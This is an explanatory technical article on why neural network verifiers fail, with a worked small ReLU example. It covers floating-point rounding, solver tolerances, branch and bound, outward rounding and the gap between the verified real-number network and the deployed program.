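# Why neural network verification fails: telling numerical error from combinatorial difficulty, poor convergence and nondeterminism

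## What a verifier does and how it can fail

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as specified on every input in a given set. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and returns another list, such as one score for each class the image might belong to. Testing covers only the inputs that someone thinks to try, so it can miss the small, deliberately chosen changes to an image that can flip a classifier's answer. A verifier is a program that tries to find either a proof that the network meets its specification or an input that violates it.

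The networks vary widely in size. The test problems listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) include an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 5 inputs and about 13,000 parameters, and an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

Verifiers often fail, and their output rarely shows why. When a verifier reaches its time limit, it may have had too many cases to examine, or rounding may have kept an otherwise sufficient bound slightly below zero. When it wrongly declares a network safe, the cause may be lost numerical precision or a bug. Telling these causes apart requires some definitions.

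### The verification problem

An instance is one verification problem, consisting of a network, a set of inputs, a property that should hold on that set, and usually a time limit. The most studied property is robustness. A network is robust around a correctly classified image x₀ if no change of at most ε per pixel alters the predicted class. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr et al., 2026) expresses this property using a margin. If f_y(x) is the score of the correct class and f_k(x) the score of a rival class k, the margin μ(x) is the smallest difference f_y(x) − f_k(x) over all rivals. The network is robust exactly when the minimum of μ(x) over the input set is greater than zero. Many other properties can be expressed in a similar way, because one can usually define a quantity that stays positive as long as the property holds.

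The verifier's verdict is either that it has proved the property or that the property is violated. If it reports a violation, it should supply a counterexample. It can also end without an answer (unknown, timeout or crash). Competition papers write "unsat" for proved and "sat" for violated because the tools receive the conditions a counterexample must meet, so "unsatisfiable" means that no input meets them.

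A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" for a false property, and complete if, given enough time and memory, it settles every instance. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness slightly differently, calling a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. Under that definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, even though its "true" answers are very weak evidence that the property holds.

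Their more consequential point is that a verifier can be sound for the network on paper and still report "proved" for a property that the running network violates. The network on paper computes with real numbers, while the one on a chip computes with rounded numbers, in an order that hardware and software libraries determine. Calling a verifier "sound" therefore means little without specifying which of these two functions it is sound for.

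### A small network

One very small network is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Write σ(t) = max(t, 0) for the ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and that many networks apply between layers. Let the input be a single number x between 0 and 1, and let the margin be

μ(x) = γ + σ(x + 1) − σ(x) − 1,

where γ is a constant that one can make as small as one likes. The property is μ(x) > 0.

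Neither x + 1 nor x is negative on this input set, so each ReLU returns its input unchanged and the margin is μ(x) = γ + (x + 1) − x − 1 = γ. The property is therefore true for any positive γ, and "proved" is the only correct verdict.

The method that takes the least computation bounds each term of the margin separately. As x runs from 0 to 1, σ(x + 1) lies between 1 and 2, and σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. Combining the smallest σ(x + 1) with the largest σ(x) gives a lower bound of γ + 1 − 1 − 1 = γ − 1. With γ = 0.1 the bound is −0.9, which proves nothing. The bound is this low because the method treats the two terms as independent, although they share the input x. No input produces −0.9, since σ(x + 1) is smallest at x = 0 and σ(x) is largest at x = 1.

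Troxell and colleagues build full-size test problems on the same idea. Their paired-bias networks average many differences σ(s + b) − σ(s + c), with b greater than c. Each difference is at least zero because the ReLU σ never decreases, so adding a positive constant Γ guarantees a margin of at least Γ on every input. Although this proof fits on one line, the five verifiers they ran, with 600 seconds per instance, each returned the correct verdict on only 31 to 36 of the 46 instances.

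### How verifiers reach a verdict

The bound of γ − 1 came from interval arithmetic. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes the general method, which treats the network as a chain of simple functions. Starting from the input set, it uses the bounds on each function's input to compute bounds on its output, layer by layer. This takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times. In exact arithmetic the bounds are always valid, so the method is sound for the real-number network, but it is incomplete because the bounds are often too loose to prove a property that holds.

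A linear relaxation keeps more information than interval arithmetic, which stores only two numbers for each neuron. The relaxation stores two straight lines, one below the neuron's output and one above it, written in terms of earlier layers. If a ReLU's input never changes sign on the input set, a single line describes it exactly. The relaxation is inexact for unstable neurons, whose input z can be positive or negative. Suppose z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which the upper line passes through the points (l, 0) and (u, u) and the lower line is αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1 that the verifier can tune. The region between the lines contains the ReLU's graph, but also many points that are not on it. With l = −1 and u = 1, the relaxation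 permits outputs up to 1/2 at z = 0, where the true output is 0.

On the small network neither neuron is unstable, so the lines are exactly x + 1 and x. The x cancels, and the bound is γ. The example is therefore hard only for methods that discard the dependence on the shared input, which makes it useful because we know exactly what information was lost.

When a bound falls below zero, the property may be false or the bound may just be loose. Branch and bound then splits the instance and bounds each part separately. One way is to split the input set. If the small network's input range is split at x = 1/2, interval arithmetic gives a bound of γ − 1/2 on each half, which is better than γ − 1. Another way is to split on an unstable neuron, treating its positive and negative cases as separate subproblems in which that ReLU is linear.

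*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara et al., 2025) works through a case with two inputs. The initial bound is −2.1, but the bounding method's proposed counterexample satisfies the property, so the alarm is false and the verifier splits on a ReLU. The two subproblems get bounds of −2 and −1.8, both false alarms again. Splitting each of those gives four more: two with a bound of 0.4, which proves the property for them, one at −0.3 that is another false alarm, and one at −1.4 whose counterexample is real. The verifier then stops and returns "violated". It would have finished two subproblems sooner if it had split the subproblem at −2 before the one at −1.8.

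Splitting on ReLUs must end, because a network has finitely many of them and becomes linear once every sign is fixed. But it may take too long to be useful, since the problem is NP-complete. *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that the whole search is sound as long as the bounding method on each subproblem is sound. Conversely, an unsound bound on one subproblem can make the verdict for the whole instance wrong.

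Other verifiers write the network down exactly and hand it to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), each unstable ReLU y = σ(z), with z between l and u, gets a variable a that may only be 0 or 1, along with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. The solver then minimizes the margin. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead take a logical formula that is true when the input lies in the set, the network's equations hold and the margin is not positive. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the property is proved.

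*When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods, calls such encodings sound and complete because they represent the network exactly. This is true of the encoding but may not be true of the program that solves it, since Szász and colleagues caution that solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness. The constants l and u must also be computed, typically with interval arithmetic, and if either is wrong, the constraints exclude some of the network's actual behavior.

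The leading tools combine these methods. α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, uses them in branch and bound, and for smaller networks passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver. A failure can start in any of these components.

### Floating-point arithmetic

The bounds above assumed exact arithmetic, but most verifiers and nearly all networks use floating-point numbers. These have the form s · 2^e, where the significand s has a fixed number of binary digits and the exponent e moves the point. Single precision, the usual default in machine-learning libraries, stores 23 bits of significand and 8 of exponent; double precision stores 52 and 11. A leading digit that needs no storage brings the effective precision to 24 and 53 bits. The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers grow as the numbers get larger in magnitude.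 In single precision, the gap is 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012) just above 1 and reaches 2 just above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million).

The exact result of an operation usually falls between two representable numbers. The IEEE 754 standard requires each basic operation to behave as though it had computed the exact result and then rounded it, by default to the nearest representable number, with ties going to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0. A single addition is thus as accurate as the format allows. However, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the standard recommends functions such as the exponential but does not require programming languages to provide them, and that the 1999 standard for the C language leaves even the accuracy of addition up to the implementation.

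Errors this small can still make a true property false. The SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases in real arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues give a pair of inputs for which it decreases in single precision. It returns 0.9375 at 15 and about 0.93749994 at an input roughly 0.000003 larger.

The order of additions also affects the result, because floating-point addition is not associative. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 falls in a gap between representable numbers and rounds back to 2²⁴. Rearranged as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, it comes to 1. A network computes its output largely through long sums. A processor that splits a sum among parallel threads may add the pieces in whatever order they finish, so the result can change from one run to the next.

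The small network shows both effects. With γ = 10⁻⁸ and x = 0, computing γ + σ(1) − σ(0) − 1 from left to right in single precision gives 0, so the property μ(x) > 0 appears to fail. This happens because γ is less than half the gap between 1 and the next larger representable number, so γ + 1 rounds to 1. Adding γ last instead gives about 10⁻⁸, and the property appears to hold.

### Symptoms and causes

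A failed verification has one of five symptoms: a false "proved", a false "violated", an "unknown", a timeout or a crash. Each symptom can have any of several causes.

Numerical error is the difference between a computed value and the exact one. It comes from rounding or from the solver's tolerance, which is how far a constraint can be violated and still count as satisfied. Combinatorial difficulty means that the verifier does not finish because the number of cases grows too fast. Poor convergence means that it does not finish because successive bounds approach the needed value too slowly or level off before reaching it. Nondeterminism means that the same program gives different results on the same input.

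Software bugs are an alternative explanation to all of these. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), an essay on testing verification tools by feeding them large numbers of generated programs, reports that one such campaign found fifty bugs in Frama-C, an established analyser for C code. The essay argues for treating these tools as critical software, although a footnote expresses some doubt about how dangerous their bugs are. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in three well-established neural network verifiers.

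The table shows which causes can produce which symptoms, based on the definitions and how the methods work. It does not show how common each combination is.

| Symptom | Numerical error | Combinatorial difficulty | Convergence difficulty | Nondeterminism | Software bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "proved" | Yes: rounding lifts a bound above zero | No | No | Yes: the network runs in an order the proof did not cover | Yes |
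| False "violated" | Yes: a tolerance admits a near miss | No | Only if the tool reports a false alarm unchecked | Yes: the counterexample fails when replayed | Yes |
| Unknown | Yes: a solver gives up, or cautious rounding leaves the bound below zero | Yes, if the tool labels an exhausted budget this way | Yes: the bound settles short of zero | Yes, when a bound lies close to zero | Yes |
| Timeout | Yes: rounding keeps a bound below zero, so splitting continues | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the running time varies around the limit | Yes |
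| Crash or out of memory | Yes: overflow or invalid values | Yes: open subproblems fill the memory | Yes, by the same route | Rarely | Yes |

The only entries that rule out a cause are the two "No" entries under false "proved" and the one under false "violated". A search that is merely too large produces no verdict, so a wrong verdict suggests a problem with arithmetic, nondeterminism or a bug. Otherwise, the symptom is little help in identifying the cause.

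Experiments by Troxell and colleagues support this for wrong verdicts. They computed the exact radius within which certain networks are robust and set ε to 0.999 times that radius, so that every instance was robust by a narrow margin. Several verifiers reported violations, most of which seem to have come from numerical tolerances. They also tested instances just outside the exact radius, which are not robust, and a popular verifier reported some of them as proved. The cause was a bug in how the tool handled properties containing "or", which the developers have since fixed, although the narrow margin would have made rounding a plausible explanation too.

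Manino and colleagues found something similar among software verifiers, which check a network's C code instead of its mathematical description. They ran eight such tools on 912 problems with known answers, and one tool, CBMC, reported 121 violations that do not exist. Most of these false reports seem to come from calls to mathematical functions that CBMC models too loosely, rather than from rounding. For instance, it lets a cosine take any value between −1 and 1. CBMC also gave false alarms on networks that call no such functions, and nobody has traced those to a cause.

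False "proved" verdicts can also have causes unrelated to floating-point arithmetic. The 2022 version of another tool, ESBMC, declared 234 of the unsafe problems safe. Its developers, who include the study's authors, eventually traced this to a faulty implementation of a proof technique. Sometimes a verifier is unsound by design. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and reports "unsat" if the estimate contains no violation, a method its developer acknowledges is unsound.

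"No answer" is harder still to interpret, partly because tools label it inconsistently. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN with a limit of 45 seconds of branching per query, records queries that run out of time as "unknown". SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier in the 2026 competition, also answers "unknown", but it never splits, so it stops as soon as its bounds are insufficient. In the software study, CBMC emits an error code where other tools report a timeout. The tool 2LS returned "unknown" on 894 of the 912 problems, largely because it stops when it detects a mathematical function it does not support. Across all eight tools, more than half of the inconclusive results came close to the 900-second limit, and almost a third came within the first seconds. The early ones look more like rejected problems than searches that grew too large. The competition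 gives no points for a timeout, an error or an "unknown", so its scores do not distinguish them either.

Even genuine timeouts can have different causes. Troxell and colleagues measured several properties of instances that verifiers struggled with. In one group of 16, the gap between the interval bound and the smallest margin found by sampling was at least 200,000 times the size of that margin, which suggests very loose bounds. In another group, the margin responded to changes in more than a thousand input directions at once, which suggests a search with too many dimensions to split. These are only correlations, and the researchers claim no more than that, but a count of timeouts alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

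The distinction matters partly because some symptoms do more harm than others. A false "proved" can lead someone to deploy an unsafe network with a false guarantee. A false "violated" wastes effort on a nonexistent fault and distorts comparisons between verifiers. A timeout leaves the question unanswered, but whoever requested the check at least knows that.

The causes also call for different repairs, and choosing the wrong one can waste a lot of effort. More running time may let a search finish if it is merely large, but it won't raise a bound that has converged below zero. That takes a tighter relaxation. Higher precision or careful rounding can correct numerical error inside the verifier, but neither repairs a faulty treatment of "or". If the running network adds its numbers in an unpredictable order, even a correct proof about the real-number network doesn't establish how the running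 one behaves. Someone then has to fix the order of the additions or prove the property for every order that can occur.

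## Rounding error inside the verifier

A verifier calculates in floating-point arithmetic, so it can return a wrong verdict even if its method is sound and its code has no bugs. A single addition or multiplication in double precision shifts a result near 1 by about 10⁻¹⁶ at most. The linear and mixed-integer solvers that some verifiers call also accept solutions that break a constraint by up to a fixed tolerance, commonly 10⁻⁶, which is about ten billion times larger. Either error can change a verdict only when the smallest margin is close to zero, but how close depends on how much the rest of the calculation magnifies the error.

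"Wrong" here means wrong about the real-number network, not about the network as it runs.

### Rounded bounds

Rounding can make bound propagation produce a false bound on the small network. With γ = −10⁻⁸, the margin is negative everywhere and the property is false. Suppose the verifier splits the input range until one piece contains only the point x = 3 · 2⁻²⁵ (about 8.9 × 10⁻⁸), and computes σ(x + 1) − 1 − σ(x) + γ from left to right in single precision. The sum x + 1 lies three quarters of the way from 1 to the next representable number, 1 + 2⁻²³, so it rounds up. Subtracting 1 leaves 2⁻²³, subtracting x leaves 2⁻²⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻⁸), and adding γ leaves about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The bound is positive, so the verifier counts the piece as proved, although the true margin there is −10⁻⁸. Other pieces would still have negative bounds, so the verifier would not prove the property over the full range,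 but it would falsely prove it for an input set consisting of that one point.

In larger networks, rounding errors accumulate over long sums. By a standard result, the error in a sum of n products wᵢxᵢ, added in any order, is at most roughly n · 2⁻ᵖ · Σ|wᵢxᵢ|, where p is 24 in single precision and 53 in double. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs and Σ|wᵢxᵢ| = 1,000, this bound is about 0.06 in single precision and 10⁻¹⁰ in double. The actual error is usually much smaller because upward and downward roundings partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on that. Later layers then multiply any incoming error by their weights.

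Verifiers can also introduce errors before they compute any bounds. Many save time by merging consecutive layers whose ReLUs are always active into a single layer. To do this, they multiply the weight matrices and round the result, so they analyse a slightly different network.

### Solver tolerances

Some verifiers use the commercial solver Gurobi. According to *Tolerances and User-Scaling* in Gurobi's documentation, the solver by default treats a constraint a·x ≤ b as satisfied if a·x − b is at most 10⁻⁶, and accepts a value for an integer variable if it is within 10⁻⁵ of the nearest integer. Users can change both tolerances. They are absolute, so they stay the same whether the quantities in a constraint are around a thousandth or around a million.

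With γ = 10⁻⁷, the property is true for the small network. The verifier uses the solver to search for an input with μ(x) ≤ 0. The margin is 10⁻⁷ everywhere, which violates this constraint by less than the solver's tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so the solver accepts every x between 0 and 1 as a solution. The verifier then reports "violated" and returns a false counterexample.

Treating any minimum above −10⁻⁶ as safe can prevent such false alarms, but it can also produce false proofs, which are worse. With γ = −10⁻⁷, for example, every input violates the property and the solver correctly finds a minimum of −10⁻⁷, yet the tool reports "proved". Requiring a minimum above +10⁻⁶ is safer, but it leaves the true property at γ = 10⁻⁷ unproved.

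Even that stricter threshold isn't enough in general, because a violation of 10⁻⁶ in one constraint can grow as it passes through others. Gurobi gives an example with a chain of six constraints, each multiplying a quantity by 10. The first quantity must not be negative, but the solver may accept −10⁻⁶, which makes the last one −1. A network encoded layer by layer has the same structure, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on each constraint does not mean that the margin is accurate to 10⁻⁶.

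The mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU can also introduce error. It includes the constraint y ≤ u·a, where a must be 0 or 1. Suppose the neuron's input z can range from −100 to u = 100 and equals −50, so its true output y is 0. The solver may accept a = 10⁻⁵ as zero, which allows y to be as large as 0.001, a thousand times the tolerance on constraints. In Gurobi's example, the constant in place of u is 10⁶, and a variable that should be zero can reach 9.999. Gurobi suggests replacing such constraints with logical ones ("if a = 0, then y = 0"), which may be more accurate but often take longer to solve.

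Looser bounds make u larger, and the error with it. A weak relaxation, which ordinarily costs only time, can therefore also cost accuracy.

All these loopholes let in solutions that don't exist, so they mostly produce false counterexamples. The false violations that Troxell and colleagues found just inside the exact robustness radius fit this pattern. False proofs arise when a solver misses a solution that does exist. Gurobi demonstrates this with a linear program of 975 constraints and 2,172 variables, in which the variables are multiplied by random factors. This rescaling doesn't change the problem mathematically. With factors of up to 10⁷, the solver still found the right optimum, but it needed 16,200 iterations instead of 1,022 and warned of large violations. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stopped almost at once and reported that the problem was "infeasible or unbounded". In a verification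 instance with bounded inputs, a tool would naturally treat that result as "proved".

Both kinds of mistake occur on problems that nobody rescaled. *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming* (Cook, Koch and colleagues, 2013) describes a problem that checks part of a chip's design, where any solution would reveal a flaw. The problem was constructed to have no solution, but two established solvers, run with different settings, returned solutions with objective values of 83, 84 and 91, because each violated the constraints only slightly. On another problem, a solver wrongly reported that no solution existed, then quickly found one after the researchers turned off its preliminary simplification step.

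That simplification step can affect the answer even when the solver behaves as documented. A problem that requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰ has no exact solution, but it has one within tolerance, and Gurobi warns that the solver accepts such solutions without deliberately searching for them. Changing the algorithm or its preliminary steps can therefore change whether the solver reports a solution. Someone who sees "proved" on one run and "violated" on another might blame nondeterminism, when the cause is a margin smaller than the tolerance.

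Gurobi recommends tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ as a first step in diagnosing contradictory answers. This removes the false counterexample on the small network with γ = 10⁻⁷, but fails at γ = 10⁻¹⁰. Gurobi also advises, in *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues*, that changing tolerances generally doesn't help with numerical trouble, so the step is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

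### False proofs on trained networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that a complete verifier could declare robust trained networks that were not robust when run. The verifier, MIPVerify, translates each instance into a mixed-integer program and passes it to the solver Gurobi, which works in double precision. They tested two image classifiers, one trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the other on the small colour photographs of CIFAR10. Each had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and had been trained to be robust.

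For 32 images from each dataset, they adjusted the brightness until the network only just passed MIPVerify's robustness check. They then looked for inputs that violated the robustness guarantee when the network ran in single precision under five different implementations. They found such an input for 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 66 with CIFAR10 images and 16 with MNIST images.

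Rounding in the running network contributed to these 82 cases, so they don't measure the verifier's error alone. On CIFAR10, the number of broken guarantees ranged from 6 to 25 out of 32 depending on the implementation. Because MIPVerify's verdicts were the same for all five implementations, that variation must come from the running networks. The rate of 82 out of 320 is also not an estimate of how often MIPVerify is wrong on ordinary images, since the researchers deliberately pushed the margins toward zero.

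Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear relaxations. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the adjusted ones, whereas MIPVerify reported every image in both sets as robust. CROWN's looser bounds evidently left enough slack to absorb the rounding error. That protection disappears if an attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which a neuron was exactly at its activation threshold and the rival score was only 10⁻⁷. CROWN reported it as robust, but they found violating inputs for all five implementations.

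They warn against informal fixes, such as verifying for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the rounding error is smaller than the difference. Some verifiers that propagate bounds already tracked rounding errors rigorously at the time, and PyRAT, a newer tool, does so when it runs on a CPU. Another approach is to analyse the network's floating-point code directly, but Manino and colleagues note that software verifiers scale poorly to large networks. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, still count few verifiers that rigorously account for rounding error.

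### Rounding outward

The most direct fix for bound propagation is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To add the intervals [l, u] and [l′, u′], for example, the verifier computes l + l′ rounded down and u + u′ rounded up. If the exact inputs to an operation lie within their intervals, the exact result lies within the new interval too. This holds for each operation in turn, so the final interval contains the exact margin. A positive lower bound then proves the property for the real-number network, however much rounding occurred.

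At x = 3 · 2⁻²⁵ on the small network, rounding down turns x + 1 into 1 instead of 1 + 2⁻²³. Subtracting 1 and then x leaves about −8.9 × 10⁻⁸, and adding γ = −10⁻⁸ gives roughly −10⁻⁷, so the verifier no longer produces the false proof.

The resulting bound is lower than it needs to be. If γ is +10⁻⁸ instead, the property is true, but the lower bound at this point is still about −8 × 10⁻⁸. Splitting can't improve it, because the piece is already a single point. The verifier will continue until it runs out of pieces or time, then report "unknown" or a timeout, which looks like poor convergence even though the cause is rounding. Switching to double precision makes the rounding loss about half a billion times smaller, which solves the problem for this value of γ.

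Outward rounding also takes time. PyRAT spends a lot of that time switching the processor between rounding down and rounding up. On graphics processors, PyRAT relies on the PyTorch library, which doesn't let it control the rounding direction, so its guarantee doesn't cover computations run there.

Tsao and Talbot built a verifier called JET that does round outward on graphics processors. It treats verification as a continuous constraint problem, a search for real numbers that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. JET gives each neuron an interval and narrows it by working forward from the inputs and backward from the assumption that the property fails. It then tests whether the midpoint of the remaining inputs is a counterexample. If the midpoint is not one, JET splits the widest input interval in half. Because it handles a ReLU directly as a maximum, it needs neither the variable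 a nor an integrality tolerance. It returns "unknown" if it has found no counterexample and some undecided region has shrunk to a width of 10⁻⁶.

They compared JET with four other verifiers on 9 of the 100 instances in SAT-ReLU, a test set with known answers from the 2025 competition. Each tool had five minutes per instance, and they switched off the quick counterexample searches that some tools run first.

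| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, central processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, either processor | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, central processor (rounds outward) | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, central processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, either processor (rounds outward) | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs, on two instances for which NeuralSAT, Marabou and JET all found counterexamples. Tsao and Talbot blame rounding, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't change the arithmetic while holding everything else fixed. Comparing PyRAT's two versions comes closest to such a test, but the result is inconclusive because the version that rounds outward ran out of time on both instances. A bug in a rarely used configuration could also explain α,β-CROWN's errors, since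 it had made no mistakes on SAT-ReLU in the competition, where it used a mixed-integer solver and searched for counterexamples first. Checking how far below zero the margin falls at the counterexamples would help, because rounding is unlikely to make a verifier miss a large violation.

The table also shows that a verifier with this kind of soundness can settle far fewer instances. JET settled two, both by finding counterexamples, and proved none. NeuralSAT, which relies on a mixed-integer solver with ordinary rounding, settled eight without a mistake but crashed on the ninth with a solver error. Tsao and Talbot attribute JET's timeouts to the very large number of constraints it creates and to the looseness of interval arithmetic.

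### Safe bounds from approximate solutions

In 2004 Neumaier and Shcherbina described how to compute a guaranteed bound from the approximate answer of an ordinary linear solver. This makes it unnecessary to rewrite the solver to round outward throughout, which would be slow. The method uses the dual solution, which solvers produce along with the minimum and which contains one multiplier for each constraint. Adding up the constraints, weighted by these multipliers, gives a lower bound on the quantity being minimized.

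In the small network, p stands for σ(x + 1) and q for σ(x). The constraints are p − x = 1 and q − x = 0, with x between 0 and 1, p between 1 and 2, and q between 0 and 1. The solver minimizes γ + p − q − 1. The exact multipliers, 1 and −1, give the correct minimum, γ.

Suppose that rounding makes the first multiplier 1 + 10⁻⁹. The solver's bound then becomes γ + 10⁻⁹, which is higher than the true minimum. With γ = −5 × 10⁻¹⁰ it would be positive, giving a false proof. But for any point that satisfies the constraints, the margin equals exactly

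γ + 10⁻⁹ − 10⁻⁹·p + 10⁻⁹·x.

The last two terms remain because the multiplier is inexact. Their sum is smallest at p = 2 and x = 0, where it equals −2 × 10⁻⁹, so the margin is at least γ − 10⁻⁹. This bound is valid and only 10⁻⁹ below the best possible one. It proves the property at γ = 10⁻⁷, where the solver's tolerance produced a false counterexample.

The general version works in the same way. To minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, with each xᵢ between known limits lᵢ and uᵢ, take any multipliers y that are not negative and compute the remainder r = c − Aᵀy. Every allowed x then satisfies

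cᵀx ≥ bᵀy + Σᵢ min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢuᵢ).

The inequality holds for any such y, so an approximate solution is enough. Only this last calculation needs outward rounding, provided the limits lᵢ and uᵢ are valid, which requires the bound propagation that produces them to round outward as well. A branch-and-bound search then gives proofs that are sound for the real-number network if it uses such bounds whenever it discards a subproblem and checks claims that a subproblem has no solution with the same rigor.

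Cook and colleagues tested the safe bound on 57 general optimization problems. For the first linear program in each, the bound agreed with the exact minimum to within a relative difference of 10⁻⁹ on 39 problems and was slightly looser on two. On the other 16 it was infinite, and so useless, because some variables had no known limits. On the 37 problems that every method they compared could solve, the average time (a geometric mean) was 59.4 seconds with ordinary rounding, 110.4 seconds with the safe bound, and 550.7 seconds when every linear program was solved exactly. The later discussion of exact solvers and checkable proofs covers their exact solver, which switches between several such methods.

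Neural network verification should avoid the infinite bounds, since a bounded input set gives every neuron finite limits. In deep networks, however, those limits can be very wide, which makes the correction larger. On one of the 57 problems, where the safe bounds were useless, an ordinary solver finished in 6.6 seconds after examining 155 subproblems, while the version with safe bounds needed 321,915 subproblems and almost six hours. Anyone looking only at the running time would have concluded that the problem was combinatorially hard.

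The repair can also contain mistakes. *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima of Linear Programs*, by Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, identifies sign errors in two of the formulas published in 2004. Nobody had reported the errors, even though dozens of papers cited the formulas. The team noticed them only because its own optimization software kept producing contradictory results. On a small portfolio problem with an exact minimum of −18,000, the published formula gave a "guaranteed" lower bound of about −3,023, which is above the minimum and therefore false. The corrected formula gave about −18,963, which is valid but more than 5% too low. An error as large as the first is easy to spot when the exact minimum is known, but in a verifier it would look like any other false proof.

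### Whether double precision is enough

There is some evidence that ordinary double precision is accurate enough in practice. Cook and colleagues compared ordinary and exact solutions on their 57 problems, and the optimal values differed on 12, none significantly. Tsao and Talbot report that Gurobi disagreed with a solver that gives guaranteed intervals on a system of six trigonometric equations, and they take this as evidence that Gurobi is unsound. But Gurobi's values fall outside the guaranteed intervals by only 1 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, tens of millions of times less than its tolerance. This confirms that its solutions aren't exact but gives little reason to expect wrong verdicts on networks.

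The argument becomes a proof if one can compute a bound E on the total error and the margin exceeds E. This is feasible for bound propagation, and outward rounding in effect does it automatically. Linear bounds in double precision have an error of around 10⁻¹⁶, so they can handle the small network with γ = 10⁻⁷. A mixed-integer solver's result is harder to guarantee. The solver also uses double precision, but its tolerances are far larger than its rounding errors and don't bound the error in the margin. Gurobi acknowledges in its manual that it cannot prove mathematically that its solution to a mixed-integer problem is optimal.

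Jia and Rinard show that no fixed precision is enough for every input. Their argument applies to any network that robustly assigns some image to a class but doesn't assign every image to that class. The smallest margin within ε of an image changes continuously as the image changes. It is positive for the first image and negative for some other, so it takes every small positive value somewhere between them. For any positive E, some input therefore has a true margin between 0 and E.

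Higher precision narrows the band of inputs on which the verdict could be wrong. Ordinary images should rarely fall in a narrow band by chance, so double precision with a proper error bound may be adequate for them. It is much less reassuring if an adversary chooses the inputs, since Jia and Rinard moved an image into the band just by changing its brightness.

A large margin isn't necessarily safe either. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10⁷ leaves its classifications unchanged and turns a margin of 10⁻⁷ into a margin of 1, but it also multiplies the accumulated rounding error. Whether a margin of 1 is safe therefore depends on how it compares with E. Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker could hide the multiplication by spreading it over several layers, each with a modest factor.

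## Differences between the verified network and the network that runs

Outward rounding makes a verifier's proof correct for the real-number network, but the running program also rounds, so it can still violate the property. This can happen even if the program always returns the same output for the same input.

### How one rounding reverses a property

Let γ = 2⁻³⁰ in the small network (about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰). The exact margin is γ at every input, so the property is true and a linear relaxation proves it. Suppose the deployed program computes the margin in single precision as

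((σ(x + 1) − σ(x)) − 1) + γ

and receives the input x = 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸). Each row below starts from the rounded result of the row above.

| Operation | Result before rounding | Result after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 1 + 2⁻²⁴ | 1 |
| subtract σ(x) = 2⁻²⁴ | 1 − 2⁻²⁴ | 1 − 2⁻²⁴ |
| subtract 1 | −2⁻²⁴ | −2⁻²⁴ |
| add γ | −2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻³⁰ | −2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻³⁰ |

Only the first operation rounds. Its exact result lies halfway between 1 and the next representable number, 1 + 2⁻²³, and the tie rounds to 1 because its last binary digit is 0. The ReLU leaves this unchanged. Just below 1, the gap between representable numbers is 2⁻²⁴, so the second result is exact, and so are the last two. The program returns −63 · 2⁻³⁰, about −5.9 × 10⁻⁸, and the property fails.

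This also happens at larger inputs. The rounded value of x + 1 is within 2⁻²⁴ of the exact value, so subtracting x leaves a number within 2⁻²⁴ of 1, which rounds to either 1 or 1 − 2⁻²⁴. The program's margin is therefore γ at some inputs and γ − 2⁻²⁴ at others. Between 1/2 and 1, a quarter of single-precision inputs give the lower value. The property holds for the real-number network whenever γ is positive, but it holds for the program only if γ is greater than 2⁻²⁴.

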